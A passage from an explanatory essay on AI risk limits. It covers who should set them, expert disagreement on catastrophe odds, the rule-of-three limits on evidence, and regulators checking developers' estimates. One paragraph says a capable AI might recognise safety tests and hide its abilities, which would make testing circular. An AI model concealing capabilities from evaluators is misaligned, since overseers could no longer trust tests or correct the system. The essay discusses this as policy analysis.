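Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have the most legitimate claim to set a limit, and Russell has asked governments to set one for each type of harm. Public opinion should matter too, but respondents to the surveys of AI risk mentioned here estimated how likely a catastrophe is, not how much risk they would accept. Someone who thinks the chance is 5 percent might accept that risk in exchange for a cure for cancer, or might refuse a risk a thousand times smaller.

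### Whether anyone could enforce a limit

The main practical objection to all these limits is that nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports expert estimates from 99 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. In its survey, the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. That may be because they overlooked the danger, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to study its safety.

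Estimates also depend on who answers and how researchers ask. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was about 50 percent, ten times the median among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who attends such an event, and partly to changes in the question and progress in AI between the surveys.

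Experience cannot show soon enough that the risk of an AI catastrophe is acceptably low. By the rule of three, it would take 45,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 15,000, and 300 million years for Russell's 1 in 100 million. AI developers cannot calculate the risk from the reliability of the parts, as aircraft makers do, because they do not understand well enough why their systems fail. Ziosi and colleagues note that no relevant historical data exist on loss of human control.

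Safety tests help less with AI than trials do with drugs because a capable AI system, unlike a drug, might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Häggström argues that the tests are then circular, because researchers can trust the results only if they already know that the system is not deceiving them. Tests could still expose an obviously dangerous system. They work roughly this way in Bostrom's model, where they cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk of catastrophe from a 20 percent risk.

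A company that must stay below a risk limit also has a reason to estimate the risk as low. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures or require outside assessors. Different assessors could estimate different steps, such as how much a model helps an attacker obtain a biological agent and how much it helps them release it, so that a favourable answer is harder to arrange. Because the estimates would still be unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions for now but not determine them.

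Häggström and Russell would make developers prove that a system is safe enough before releasing it, which is how drug approval works. With a limit of 1 in 100 million, or even 1 in 15,000, this would amount to a ban on any system that could plausibly cause extinction, because no available evidence could show that the risk was below the limit. Regulators would not accept a company's inability to measure a drug's risk in a trial as grounds for approving it, though someone who wants AI development to continue may see the same inability as a reason to reject numerical limits.

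A limit could still be useful when the estimates are far above it. If a company's own leaders put the risk at 10 percent, regulators don't need a precise figure to see that it exceeds 0.3 percent. But they would also have to apply the limit to independent estimates, or the company could avoid it by no longer publishing its own.
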